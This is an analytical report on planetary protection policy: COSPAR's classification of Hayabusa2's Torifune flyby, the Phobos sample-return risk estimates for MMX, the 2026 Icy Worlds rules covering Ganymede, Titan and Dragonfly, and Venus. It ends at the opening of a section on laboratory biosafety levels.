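The two asteroids on Hayabusa2's extended mission had to be classified after the spacecraft left Earth. *Overview of Hayabusa2 extended mission's flyby of Near-Earth Asteroid (98943) Torifune* (Hirabayashi, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mission chose them. One option was to swing past Venus on the way to a different asteroid, but that would have taken the spacecraft too close to the Sun for its original thermal design. The team instead chose a flyby of Torifune, followed by arrival at 1998 KY26, a very small asteroid.

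The spacecraft had been in space since 2014, so nobody could sterilise it for its new targets. The team proposed Category I for Torifune, and COSPAR's panel approved the request on 12 May 2025. Torifune qualified for Category I because it is not of direct interest for understanding chemical evolution or the origin of life.

This judgement depended on telescope observations, since no spacecraft had visited Torifune. An early classification put it in a rarer group of asteroids that may be rich in some of the oldest minerals in the solar system. Later measurements of its reflected light suggested that it was a stony asteroid similar to Itokawa, made of the same material as ordinary chondrites, a common type of meteorite. The 1998 report linked ordinary chondrites to the heat-altered asteroids that belong in Category I.

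The flyby carried a real chance of a collision. The team planned to fly past Torifune, which is about 450 metres wide, at 5.25 km per second and 1 to 10 km from its centre. In October 2025 the asteroid's predicted position at the encounter was still uncertain by 14.6 km, so the team needed better measurements before it could safely aim so close. A crash would have ended the mission, but under Category I, planetary protection rules did not require the team to prevent one.

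The case for Category I rests on what Torifune is made of, and would have been the same if Hayabusa2 had still been on the ground. The team also proposed the higher Category II for 1998 KY26, where the spacecraft may attempt a landing. This evidence suggests that the panel, unlike NASA with Curiosity, did not choose a category to suit a spacecraft that could no longer be changed.

Neither category limits the number of microbes on a spacecraft, so missing the chance to clean Hayabusa2 did not affect its compliance. If the team had wanted to visit somewhere in Category III or IV, it would have had to show by calculation that an uncleaned spacecraft was safe enough, or choose another target.

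## The Martian moons: a sample that might contain Mars

Mars's moons, Phobos and Deimos, look much like asteroids, and scientists know of no habitable place on either. A sample containing only material native to the moons would be as easy to classify as one from Ryugu. But large impacts on Mars throw rock into space, and some of it lands on the moons. Phobos orbits only about 6,000 km from Mars, so a scoop of its soil could include Martian grains that COSPAR would want contained if a spacecraft had collected them on Mars itself.

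COSPAR's definition of unrestricted return does not handle this mixture well because it depends on whether a body has indigenous life, and a Martian microbe on Phobos would not be indigenous to Phobos. Read literally, the definition would allow unrestricted return from Phobos no matter how much living material had fallen on it. Several of the six questions share this weakness. Japan's space agency, JAXA, needed a better approach for Martian Moons eXploration (MMX), its mission to bring back soil from Phobos.

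### One chance in a million

Two teams estimated how likely a sample from the moons was to contain something alive. Patel, Summers and colleagues carried out the first study, SterLim, with ESA funding. Fujita, Kurosawa and colleagues, on JAXA's team, published the first part of their work as *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return from Martian moons* (2019). Both teams used the criterion that the chance of a returned sample containing even one unsterilised particle 10 nanometres or more across must be below one in a million. Ten nanometres is far smaller than any known cell. Fujita and colleagues attribute the criterion to COSPAR's policy, although the 2026 version sets no probability for the return journey.

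In 2016 NASA and ESA asked for independent advice, and the US National Academies and the European Science Foundation set up a joint committee to review both studies. The National Academies published the committee's report, *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons*, in 2019.

### From a Martian crater to a sample

Each team estimated how many Martian microbes would survive each stage of the journey from the ground to a moon. The table gives their main assumptions and results for Phobos.

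| Stage | European team | Japanese team |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes per kilogram of Martian ground | 100,000 to 10 billion | Up to 100 million |
| Martian material reaching Phobos | 1.6 million kg | 50 million kg |
| Microbes surviving the launch from Mars | All | 10% |
| Microbes surviving the flight through Mars's atmosphere | Not modelled | Most, in rocks large enough to reach Phobos |
| Microbes surviving the impact on Phobos | About 10%, below 2 km/s | About 1 in 10,000 |
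| Material staying where it first lands | 78% | 22% |

Nobody knows whether microbes live in Martian ground, or how many. The European team took its figures from soil in the Atacama Desert, and the Japanese team also considered the dry valleys of Antarctica, which are colder and so more like Mars. Fujita and colleagues conceded that any baseline was "of political nature rather than of scientific". They did find one independent check, the composition of the Martian air. Microbes living on gases in the air would change its composition, so the measured composition limits how many there can be. If that maximum population were spread through the top 200 metres of the crust, each kilogram would hold about 40 million cells, which is close to the Japanese estimate.

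Both teams concluded that most of the Martian material on the moons comes from impacts that left craters more than 10 km wide, and that radiation has sterilised anything that arrived more than about a million years ago. The main concern was therefore Zunil, a young crater about 10 km wide near the Martian equator. The European team at first averaged the arriving material over time, while the Japanese team simulated five recent craters individually. The Japanese team estimated that about 30 times as much material reached Phobos, and the National Academies committee could not determine why the results differed.

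The teams also differed on how many microbes would survive the launch. ESA had not asked the European team to study heating during the launch, so the team assumed that every microbe survived. In the Japanese simulation, rock thrown fast enough to reach Phobos heated to more than 700°C. Some Martian meteorites show no sign of such heating, however, so the Japanese team settled on a survival rate of 10%. The committee considered this rate reasonable but noted that it lacked significant experimental support.

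The flight through the atmosphere mattered less. The Japanese team found that air resistance would stop the smallest fragments, and that larger ones would stay cool enough inside for most microbes to survive. The committee doubted this size limit, because a large impact throws up roughly as much rock as there is air above the crater, so the first fragments would push the air aside for those behind them. But the committee agreed that the flight would not sterilise much.

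### Firing microbes at imitation Phobos soil

The largest disagreement was about what happens when a rock hits Phobos. The European team packed bacteria and a virus into holes in the backs of basalt slugs 3 mm wide and fired them from a gas gun into imitation Phobos soil. Results varied greatly between shots, but the team adopted a survival rate of about 10% for speeds below 2 km per second. Its fastest shots reached 1.8 km per second, although the study was supposed to cover speeds up to 4.5 km per second.

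The Japanese team calculated that most Martian rocks would hit the moons at between 1 and 20 km per second. It had no experiments of its own at those speeds, so it fitted a curve to the European results and extended it, which lowered the estimated survival rate to about 1 in 10,000. The European team told the committee that its data did not support such broad conclusions. The committee also considered the extrapolation ill-advised and had doubts about the experiments. Hot gas in the gun may have killed some organisms before the impact, while the back of the slug may have been unusually safe for them. These errors would bias the result in opposite directions, so nobody can tell whether 10% is too high or too low.

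The teams also disagreed about where the debris ends up. In the European model, most of it stays near the surface, spread evenly over the moon. In the Japanese model, a rock 10 cm wide makes a crater about 10 metres across and leaves a fifth of its fragments there, mixed into soil up to a metre deep. The rest settles over the whole moon in a layer less than 0.1 mm thick, which radiation sterilises within a few thousand years. If the Japanese team is right, the risk depends heavily on where the spacecraft lands, because most of the surface would be nearly free of living Martian material but a recent crater could still contain some.

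### Radiation and drying

Phobos has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays, so radiation steadily kills anything that survives the landing. The committee modeled the decline as N = N₀e^(−t/T), where N₀ is the number of living microbes at the start, N is the number left after time t, and T is the timescale over which they die. For buried microbes on Phobos, T is about 108,000 years. If Zunil is a million years old, about 1 in 10,000 of the microbes that survived the landing are still alive.

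Both teams relied on European experiments in which researchers dried and froze organisms on aluminium slides and exposed them to gamma rays. Aluminium can scatter extra radiation into the cells and form reactive chemicals, so the organisms may tolerate more radiation than they did in these experiments.

The committee also thought both teams had missed an important hazard to microbes. The surface of Phobos warms to about 27°C by day, and in a vacuum this dries out and kills even the most radiation-resistant microbes within months. This was one of the committee's reasons for its recommendation, but it is a weak one for MMX. The daily warming sterilises only about the top centimetre and has little effect below 2 cm, and Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Nhật Bản phóng thành công tàu thăm dò vệ tinh sao Hỏa* reports that MMX is to collect material from at least 2 cm down.

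### Why neither team could settle it

The Japanese team's result was close to the limit, as multiplying its rounded figures shows. A 100-gram sample from Phobos would contain at most about 0.01 grams of debris from Zunil. At 100 million microbes per kilogram, that debris would have held 1,000 microbes before the Zunil impact. If a tenth survived the launch, 1 in 10,000 of those survived hitting Phobos, and 1 in 10,000 of the rest survived the radiation, the expected number of living microbes in the sample is 0.000001, exactly the one-in-a-million limit. With the European figure of 10% survival on hitting Phobos, it would be one in a thousand.

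The Japanese team's full analysis was more elaborate but had the same difficulty. The team told the committee that it could not say whether the probability was above or below one in a million.

According to Fujita and colleagues, the European study had found a high probability that a mission would exceed the limit. In its advice to the committee, the European team first recommended unrestricted return, then changed to restricted return after studying individual craters. It was concerned that Mars might have a large young crater that nobody had identified. If such a crater were 100,000 years old, the radiation equation gives a survival rate of about 40% for microbes that survived landing on Phobos, roughly 4,000 times the rate for debris from Zunil.

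The European team argued that calling Phobos free of Martian life would require more than 99.9999% certainty that all such craters were ancient. This follows from a one-in-a-million limit, but it is hard to imagine a survey of a whole planet providing such certainty. The committee thought it highly unlikely that a large young crater had escaped detection, but did not give a probability. It cited a 2014 search by Werner and colleagues that appeared to have found all those younger than 20 million years.

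### The comparison with meteorites

To address the problem, the Japanese team compared the amount of Martian material that reaches the Earth naturally, as meteorites, with the amount a spacecraft would bring. The committee repeated the comparison with its own estimates, and the National Academies report sets out the calculation.

The Zunil impact threw about 20 billion kg of rock off Mars fast enough to escape the planet. Roughly 0.5% of that, or 100 million kg, has reached the Earth over the past million years. The 100-gram Phobos sample would contain about 0.01 grams of the same debris, so about ten trillion times as much has already reached the Earth naturally.

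A fair comparison must also account for how many microbes survive each route. A meteorite is exposed to radiation from all sides during its journey, whereas soil on Phobos is exposed only from above. But the meteorite avoids a high-speed collision with a solid moon, and its interior can stay cool as it falls through Earth's atmosphere. Some rocks also reach Earth within months of leaving Mars, before radiation can do much harm.

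Those early arrivals dominate the committee's total for the past million years, but they landed long before there were people, so its estimate for the past 50 years is more useful. The committee calculated that if Mars has life, meteorites from Zunil have brought Earth about a billion times as many living microbes in that period as the sample would. This figure looks too high. Spread evenly over a million years, 100 million kg is 100 kg a year, or 5,000 kg in 50 years. With the committee's survival rates, that gives about 50 million times as many microbes as the sample, which doesn't change the conclusion.

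The comparison works where the direct calculation failed because the most uncertain number, the density of microbes in Martian ground, appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels. The committee added that a large young crater would not invalidate the result, presumably because the same impact would also have sent rock to Earth.

However, the ratio shows only that the sample would add almost nothing to the Earth's existing exposure, not that the sample meets the one-in-a-million limit. The committee still wrote that it was confident samples from 2 to 10 cm down would be below the established limits, which is more than the Japanese team had been willing to claim.

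The argument is nevertheless much stronger for Phobos than for Mars. Any Martian microbe on Phobos has already been through an impact and a trip through space, as it would have been in a meteorite. But rock needs a speed of about 3.8 km per second to reach Phobos and more than 5 to escape Mars, so a microbe might survive the launch to Phobos but not the launch to Earth. The committee judged that the faster launch only modestly reduced the number of microbes reaching Earth, and a microbe that delicate would also have to survive hitting Phobos.

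### What the committee recommended

The committee recommended unrestricted return for samples from both moons and did not ask for any containment. It cited the killing of microbes at each stage of the journey, their drying out on the surface, and the comparison with meteorites.

It also saw no reason to treat the moons differently, since the studies pointed in opposite directions. The European team had found that Deimos met the limit and Phobos might not. The Japanese team expected less Martian material on Deimos but more surviving microbes, because the rocks would hit it more slowly.

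The committee found no need for different rules for samples from depths of 0 to 2 cm and 2 to 10 cm, but made no recommendation about deeper samples. It also stated that its findings do not apply to missions that collect samples from Mars itself. Those samples would not be exposed to the hazards on which the case for Phobos depends, and material from ground containing liquid water or recent ice might never survive the natural journey to Earth.

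The committee also recommended that planetary protection specialists develop a formal method for tracking how uncertainties build up when one model feeds into another. With the extended impact curve, for example, any error in the European experiments carried through to the Japanese results.

### COSPAR's decision

COSPAR's panel accepted unrestricted return for MMX in 2019. Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues (2023), in *Planetary protection*, call this a "special categorization" and write that the samples would pose no threat to the biosphere "after careful handling". Unrestricted return does not require careful handling, so scientists who handle the samples carefully will do so for other reasons.

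MMX's outbound journey is in Category III, which is unusual for a mission with unrestricted Earth return. COSPAR notes that such missions are typically in Category I or II on the way out. The team therefore had to guard against contaminating Mars, even though the spacecraft may bring Martian grains to Earth without containment. The policy's tables of target bodies do not name Phobos or Deimos, so a later mission to either moon would probably need its own decision.

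For most other bodies, scientists choose the return class based on the body's composition and history. The decision on Phobos depended mainly on the age of a crater on Mars, the speed of the rock it threw out, and how much of that rock had landed on Earth. New evidence about Mars could therefore reopen the classification even if scientists learned nothing new about Phobos. The comparison with meteorites makes that unlikely for MMX, but if it happened, COSPAR's abandonment clause could keep the spacecraft from returning to Earth.

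### MMX in flight

JAXA postponed MMX's planned 2024 launch after the first flight of its new H3 rocket failed, according to Alto Adige's *Lanciata la sonda giapponese MMX verso una luna di Marte*. ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars’s moon Phobos* (2026) reports that the spacecraft left Tanegashima Space Center at 04:41 Japanese time on 20 October 2026. JAXA soon confirmed that the spacecraft was stable and had deployed its solar panels.

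MMX should reach Mars in August 2027 and spend about three years studying Phobos. It will release a small French and German rover to examine the surface, then attempt two landings, planned for 2029. International Business Times' *Japan Launches MMX Mission to Return First Samples From Mars Moon Phobos* describes a coring device on a robotic arm and a second sampler that uses pressurised gas to collect loose soil. The target is at least 10 grams, a tenth of what the committee assumed, which reduces the expected amount of Martian material tenfold.

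The spacecraft is due to leave the Martian system in November 2030 and drop its capsule over Australia in July 2031. China's Tianwen-3 is due back at around the same time with samples from Mars, which its team should contain or sterilise. Scientists may open the Phobos sample in an ordinary laboratory. The Japanese team estimates that a 10-gram sample would contain at most about a milligram of debris from Zunil.

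## Icy worlds and Venus: classifying by the limits of known life

On the icy moons and dwarf planets beyond Mars, microbes from a spacecraft might grow in an ocean or a layer of warm ice below the surface. Under the 2026 policy, every mission to one of these bodies starts in Category III if it flies past or orbits, and in Category IV if it lands. To qualify for the lighter Category II, a team has to show by calculation that its spacecraft is very unlikely to reach that ocean or ice.

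### The old rules and the asterisk

These bodies never fitted the categories easily. In 2000 a National Research Council committee tried to extend the scheme to Jupiter's moon Europa but could not agree on a method, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012). The committee instead recommended that each mission have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever contaminating Europa's ocean with even one living organism.

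COSPAR later put Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus in Categories III and IV. It kept the number but limited the period to 1,000 years from the start of the 21st century. The other icy bodies stayed in Category II. COSPAR marked some of them II*, including Ganymede, Titan, Triton, Pluto, Pluto's moon Charon, and the largest objects in the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. For these, a team had to meet special requirements before the category became final. An archived NASA list described the moons in this group as having a "remote potential" for contamination of liquid water. COSPAR now calls this process of confirming the category cumbersome.

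The asterisk also did not reliably indicate which bodies concerned scientists most. In 2012 the National Academies named Europa, Enceladus, Titan and Triton as the icy bodies of greatest concern, but Titan and Triton were in Category II*, while Europa and Enceladus were in Categories III and IV.

The 2026 policy abolishes II* and initially treats all Icy Worlds alike. In *Planetary Protection of Icy Worlds*, a set of slides from the subcommittee that drafted the change, Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) preferred "Icy Worlds" to "Ocean Worlds" because a body could be habitable with only slush or warm ice inside. When a team decides whether a body's outermost layer is mostly ice, it ignores thin coatings such as the organic soil on Titan. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected Icy Worlds. The omission of Uranus's moon Umbriel is probably an oversight, since it is round and icy like its neighbours.

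In the earlier categories that Doran and colleagues list, 19 of the 27 were in plain Category II, without an asterisk, and Ceres makes 20. A team sending a mission to any of these once had to write only brief paperwork, and now has to do an analysis to qualify for the same treatment. This could be hardest for the least explored bodies, because the team needs data to show that a moon is safe to hit. *Review of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Update for Icy Worlds Exploration* (Tobie, Bouquet and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gaps in knowledge about the moons of Uranus and the more remote icy worlds.

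The new rules do not apply to missions already in flight or in advanced development. COSPAR does not say exactly when development counts as advanced. ESA's JUICE and NASA's Europa Clipper are both flying to Jupiter, so they are exempt.

### Why temperature replaced water

Under the old rules for Europa and Enceladus, concern began where a spacecraft could reach liquid water. It now begins where the surroundings are warmer than -28°C, the lower limit for replication that COSPAR also uses on Mars. Biologists have seen organisms replicate at temperatures as low as -18°C, and COSPAR sets the limit ten degrees lower as a margin.

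Liquid water is an imperfect guide to where life from Earth could grow. The old trigger, which relied on it, could have protected very cold brines that are too salty for life. It would also have missed relatively warm ice, although microbes live inside such ice on Earth. Doran and colleagues cite a model of Enceladus in which an ice shell 5 km thick reaches -28°C at a depth of 4 km. A spacecraft sinking through that shell would enter potentially habitable ice a kilometre before it reached the ocean.

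COSPAR's limits for replication cover water activity as well as temperature, but the test for Icy Worlds uses only temperature. Ice at -28°C has a water activity well above the limit of 0.5. *New COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (Doran, 2024) describes the assumption that water activity on Icy Worlds is always above that limit as conservative. The assumption can make the test too strict for a salty body but not too lenient.

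In a review that ESA commissioned from the European Science Foundation, Tobie and colleagues noted new studies suggesting that some organisms may keep metabolizing below these limits. They still advised COSPAR to keep the limits for replication, as long as it distinguished replication from metabolism and dormancy. This seems right for an ocean, because a microbe must multiply to spread through it. It is less reassuring if a later lander samples the same patch of ice, because scientists could mistake a dormant microbe from Earth for native life.

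### The 1,000-year analysis

A team that wants Category II first models whether its target has any environment warmer than -28°C and, if so, how deep that environment lies. It then estimates the chance that the spacecraft will reach the target's surface, which is close to 1 for a lander. It also estimates the chance of reaching other bodies in the same system, because an orbiter built to study Titan could end up on Enceladus.

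Next the team works out what happens on impact, using the worst plausible angle and speed. It must also consider how debris could move from the surface to the warm layer, such as through a crack or with slowly sinking ice, and how long that would take. If the chance that any component of the spacecraft reaches that layer within the 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000, the mission qualifies for Category II.

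A hot spacecraft can melt some of the ice around it. COSPAR does not count this temporary warmth as contamination unless the melting opens a connection to a naturally warm environment below.

The 1,000-year period starts at the beginning of this century, whereas the 50-year period for Mars starts at each launch. A spacecraft that arrives in 2100 therefore has to stay out of the warm layers for only 900 years.

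The first test counts any component that reaches the ocean, even a sterile bolt, so cleaning a spacecraft cannot move its mission into Category II. Cleaning matters only for missions that fail this test and stay in Category III or IV. Their teams have to show that the chance of a living organism from Earth reaching the warm environment is below 1 in 10,000. In calculating that chance, they may now account for how many organisms are aboard at launch and how many would survive the flight, the radiation near the target and the impact. Doran and other panel members describe this two-stage calculation in a 2026 paper as one of their additions to the original proposal.

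Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orbiter has a 10% chance of hitting an icy moon within the period, and that 2% of the moon's surface has cracks that could carry debris down in time. The chance of a component reaching warm ice is 0.1 × 0.02, or 2 in 1,000. This is 20 times the limit, so the mission stays in Category III. The team then finds 10,000 organisms aboard that could grow in such ice, and expects one in a million to survive the trip to the warm layer. That gives an expected 0.01 survivors, or roughly a 1% chance that at least one arrives alive with the debris. Multiplying this by 2 in 1,000 gives 2 in 100,000, so the mission passes the second test.

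If a lander drives or drills into a warm environment, the whole landed system has to meet the 1 in 10,000 limit, and the team has to account for sterilised parts picking up microbes again on the way.

The 2012 National Academies committee advised against calculations of this kind. *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* recounts its objection to multiplying many uncertain factors that often are not independent. The example above has this weakness. A crash violent enough to drive debris deep into a crack would also kill more of the microbes, so a team that treated depth and survival as unrelated would get the wrong answer. The first stage is less affected by this problem because it has fewer factors than the second, but its most important numbers concern the inside of a moon that nobody has drilled.

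### Ganymede: at least 7,000 years

These are the conditions on some of the main targets as Doran and colleagues summarise them. The temperatures are for midday at the equator, except those for Titan and Triton, which are single surface values.

| Moon | Surface | Connection to the interior | Earlier category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa | -143°C | Clear evidence of one, over some timescale | III/IV |
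| Enceladus | -193°C | Plumes suggest one | III/IV |
| Ganymede | -113°C | No clear evidence | II* |
| Callisto | -110°C | Possible ocean, about 100 km down | II |
| Titan | -179°C | Possible, perhaps in one direction only | II* |
| Triton | -235°C | Possible ocean under 100 to 150 km of ice | II* |

Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon and the main target of JUICE, has the simplest case for Category II. In 2013, Grasset and colleagues studied how material might get from its surface to its interior. According to COSPAR, they found that transport to ice warmer than -28°C would take at least 7,000 years across a range of impact conditions, which is seven times the period of biological exploration. An orbiter could therefore qualify for Category II even if it were certain to crash on Ganymede.

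This result is a length of time, but the policy requires a probability. If a crash is certain, the team has to be 99.99% confident that no debris reaches the ocean within 1,000 years. Any error would then come from the model of the ice, which could miss a fast route down. A sevenfold margin is comfortable for a moon with no clear sign of a connection between surface and ocean, but it does not by itself show that the odds are 1 in 10,000 or lower.

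### Titan and Dragonfly

Dragonfly is a NASA lander that will use rotors to fly between sites on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. It is due to launch no earlier than July 2028 and arrive no earlier than December 2034 (Pontefract, 2025, *Planetary Protection for Dragonfly*). NASA assigned it Category II in October 2022, under the old system. It may well be exempt from the new rules, but COSPAR cites the team's analysis as an example for others to follow.

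The main worry about Dragonfly is that the plutonium generator that keeps its interior warm could melt its way down to Titan's ocean. The ocean lies about 100 km down, with recent models ranging from 80 to 170 km. In *The Dragonfly Mission to Titan*, Turtle (2024), who heads the mission's science team, argues that the generator gives off far too little heat to reach the ocean before the plutonium runs down. If the generator broke loose in an accident, Titan's thick atmosphere and weak gravity would limit its landing speed to about 7 metres per second, and it would sink perhaps 14 cm into soft sand. If it fell into one of Titan's seas, the liquid methane would chill it.

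A plutonium-powered generator buried in porous ice could keep a small patch around itself warm enough for microbes for one or two half-lives of its fuel, or roughly 90 to 180 years. Under the 2026 policy, this does not count against the mission because the patch would freeze again without connecting to anything deeper.

The team also considered cryovolcanoes, which erupt water or slush instead of molten rock. Cassini's radar, which imaged about 46% of the surface, found only one good candidate, about 7,000 km from Dragonfly's landing area. Turtle put the chance that it is active at about 1 in 1,000. She suggested, with a question mark, another 1 in 1,000 for surface material being drawn back down into the interior. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, without accounting for the chance that a microbe could travel the 7,000 km. The second number looks like a guess, but the product would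 reach the limit only if that guess were a hundred times too low.

NASA's planetary protection officer asked for an outside review of the science. *Dragonfly Planetary Protection Categorization Independent Review* (Green, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) found no reason to change the category but listed ten findings for Titan missions to address. The reviewers were not convinced that liquid methane flowing underground could never carry material downwards, and they wanted the team to consider a wider range of ice thicknesses. They added that warm, slowly churning ice might begin only 7 to 40 km below the surface, and that microbes might live in pockets of salty water within it. An asteroid or comet that later struck Titan could break through the colder ice above and deliver material there immediately.

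That last finding matters more now that the trigger is temperature, because the distance to protect may be 7 km rather than 100 km. Even 7 km is a long way for debris to travel in 1,000 years, and the impact would have to be large and hit the right place. The new trigger could also reduce the concern about Titan. Doran and colleagues give the temperature of its ammonia-rich internal water as about -100°C, and if that is right, no known Earth organism could grow in the ocean. Lorenz and colleagues, writing about Dragonfly in 2026, put the chance of introducing living organisms into the ocean at much less than 1 in 10,000.

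The calculation does not cover what Dragonfly might leave on the surface. Green and colleagues warned that wind or rivers could gather its microbes in one place, where a later mission might mistake them for native life. This could happen even if the microbes never grew. Tobie and colleagues also treated organic contamination as a critical concern, and wanted missions to Icy Worlds to have comprehensive inventories of organic and inorganic materials.

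Dragonfly will be much cleaner than Category II requires. Its main chemical instrument has to detect molecules at 500 parts per billion, so the team allows no more than 50 parts per billion of any single organic compound from Earth on the surfaces that touch samples. Pontefract states that planetary protection did not drive this requirement. A mission with a less sensitive instrument would not have this reason to be so clean.

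### Europa and Enceladus

COSPAR expects missions to Europa and Enceladus to stay in Categories III and IV. Europa may have pockets of water close to its surface, and plumes of ice and vapour escape from Enceladus through cracks near its south pole. If material can come up that easily, a mission team would find it very hard to show that nothing could go down within 1,000 years. Tobie and colleagues report that, in updated models, contamination can reach a subsurface ocean in less than 1,000 years, especially through the cracks on Enceladus or the broken terrain on Europa.

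Teams will therefore have to pass the second test. The spore count used for Mars is poorly suited to it because it misses the cold-loving microbes that might thrive under the ice. COSPAR asks teams to look for the organisms that could survive the journey and multiply in that environment, and says that methods to find, count and kill them still need to be developed.

### Ceres, included to be safe

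Doran and colleagues initially found it unclear whether Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt, met the definition of an Icy World, and they handled it separately. Parts of its surface may not be mostly ice. In *Thoughts on suggestions by COSPAR PPP to update the PP policy*, Neveu (2024) asked what would be lost by lowering the threshold from 50% ice to 20% so that Ceres would qualify, or whether Ceres should count as a small body instead.

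COSPAR kept the majority-ice rule and still included Ceres. It cites a general consensus that Ceres's outer layer is more than half ice, and signs of deep liquid and recent surface activity. It acknowledges that water activity in some places may be below the limit for life, and calls the inclusion conservative. If those places are too dry, the temperature test will be stricter on Ceres than biologically necessary.

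Tobie and colleagues instead proposed defining an Icy World as a body that probably has a global ice-rich layer and may once have had enough heat for lasting liquid water. Titan and Ceres would then qualify without special explanations. This definition is tidier, but people would have to judge a body's heating history before they could say which rules apply. Roundness and surface ice are easier to check, and the analysis can still place a cold, inactive world in Category II.

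The practical effect on Ceres missions is large. When NASA's Dawn mission ended at Ceres, its orbit had to remain stable for 50 years, according to COSPAR slides (2023). Planners who want Category II for a future orbiter have to consider what happens over nearly 1,000 years.

### Bringing samples back

The temperature limit cannot be used to decide whether a returned sample is dangerous, because it describes where organisms from Earth can multiply, and a native organism might have other limits. *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls the limits of life that evolved on an Icy World "unknowable" until someone discovers that life. It therefore proposes restricted return for every sample from an Icy World.

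The 2026 policy instead applies the six questions used for asteroids and comets. The drafters thought these questions would almost certainly lead to restricted return for all the bodies they had listed. But unlike a blanket rule, the questions allow exceptions, because a single "yes" removes the need for containment.

Europa could be misclassified because one question is whether a body has received enough radiation to sterilise organisms from Earth, and intense radiation from Jupiter's belts strikes Europa's surface. A team that wanted to scrape up surface frost might answer "yes" and claim unrestricted return, even though the ocean below is shielded and may have supplied the frost recently. The policy's glossary lists Europa and Enceladus as restricted return bodies, which should rule out such a claim, but stating their status in the rule itself would be safer.

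Neveu, commenting before the change, already described restricted return as the policy for these two moons, so COSPAR's editorial is not quite right to say that guidance on samples was previously absent even for them.

Neveu also asked which outbound category a sample return mission to an Icy World should have. Under the older policy, a restricted return meant Category IV on the way out unless COSPAR exempted the mission. In the new text, the team should meet the guidelines of whichever outbound category applies. This could allow a spacecraft to fly to Titan in Category II, with no limit on its microbes, and bring back a sample that scientists must test for life. But another passage includes the Category IV guidelines among those for restricted return, which suggests that the mission would have to meet them too. The stricter reading makes more sense, because a contaminated spacecraft could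 easily produce the false positives that COSPAR wants to avoid.

### Venus: too dry and too acid

Venus has stayed in Category II. Its surface is hot enough to melt lead, but parts of its clouds are mild, so the clouds are the only place where anyone seriously thinks life could exist. NASA already placed Venus missions in Category II when the National Research Council examined the category in a 2006 letter report.

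The question became more pressing in September 2020, when a team led by the astronomer Jane Greaves announced signs of phosphine in Venus's clouds. On Earth, microbes and industry produce this gas, and the team knew of no chemical process on Venus that could explain the amount it reported. The Verge quoted the biological chemist Rakesh Mogul, who wondered whether a platform hovering in the clouds for a long time could contaminate them, and how anyone would prevent it.

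COSPAR's panel reviewed Venus's category and left it unchanged. *The COSPAR planetary protection requirements for space missions to Venus* (Zorzano, Olsson-Francis and colleagues, 2023) repeats the policy's reasoning that Venus is of significant interest for the study of life's origins but that the chance of harmful contamination is remote. Contamination is unlikely because the clouds are acidic and lack water. Their droplets are mostly concentrated sulphuric acid, which binds water so tightly that very little is available to an organism. The panel concludes that orbiters, landers and entry probes need no extra measures. It would reconsider if new observations showed that the water content and pH of the clouds were orders of magnitude higher.

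A small correction to the measurements would therefore make no difference. COSPAR could not use temperature alone for every world. For icy moons, the drafters assume that enough water is available and consider only temperature. In the clouds of Venus, the temperature would suit many microbes, but the lack of water rules them out.

Other astronomers soon questioned the detection of phosphine, and scientists also dispute what could be making it. Both questions were still open in 2024, when *Source of phosphine on Venus*, a review subtitled "An unsolved problem", was published. Confirming the gas would not by itself move outbound missions out of Category II, because the acid would be no more hospitable to a microbe from Earth.

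### Limits for Earth life, applied to other life

These limits all come from organisms on Earth, which is not much of a weakness when assessing forward contamination, because the microbes on a spacecraft also come from Earth. If those microbes cannot multiply in sulphuric acid or in ice at -100°C, it does not matter whether other forms of life could.

It has more force where the aim is to study native life. *Comments for NAS Panel on Planetary Protection*, a response to the Icy Worlds proposal presented to the National Academies, asked COSPAR to address Titan's organic environments, where some scientists think life might exist in liquid hydrocarbons. Titan's methane seas are far below -28°C, so they don't count in the new test. Microbes from Earth would not grow in them, but organic material from a spacecraft could still confuse a search for native life. An inventory of that material helps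 with this problem in a way that a limit on spores would not.

The objection is strongest for returned samples. COSPAR accepted it for the icy worlds, where it did not let the temperature limit decide how to classify a sample, but has not done so for Venus. The policy classifies every return from Venus as unrestricted, a category meant for bodies that scientists agree have no native life, without applying the six questions. Yet the 2023 review's argument from acidity and dryness shows only that life from Earth could not grow there.

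The practical risk is probably very small. An organism adapted to concentrated acid with almost no water would be badly suited to nearly everywhere on Earth, and it might not survive ordinary moisture. But that is a judgement about a hypothetical organism, and COSPAR declined to make that kind of judgement for Europa. If a mission to bring back cloud droplets from Venus is ever approved, its team should have to answer the same six questions as a team returning samples from an icy moon.

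## Biosafety levels: how a pathogen is assigned to a laboratory

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. There are four levels, and the planned laboratories for Mars samples would base their containment on the highest. Biosafety officials usually have the organism available to study and often know whom it has made ill, whereas COSPAR has to classify places that might hold life nobody has seen. Even so, biosafety officials can disagree about how to contain an organism.

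The standard US manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. According to its foreword, the manual is advisory and not intended as a regulation, though some people use it as one. Like COSPAR's policy, it becomes binding when a funder or government writes it into its own rules.

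### What each level adds

BSL-1 is for well-understood microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*. Staff can work on an open bench, but they wash their hands, keep food out of the room and decontaminate waste. The room needs little more than a door, a sink and surfaces that are easy to clean.

BSL-2 is for agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*. *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria Based on Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* lists three differences from BSL-1. Staff have specific training in handling pathogens and work under experienced scientists. Access is restricted during the work. Any procedure that might create splashes or infectious aerosols (droplets or particles small enough to float in the air) takes place in a biosafety cabinet or similar equipment. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure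 that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

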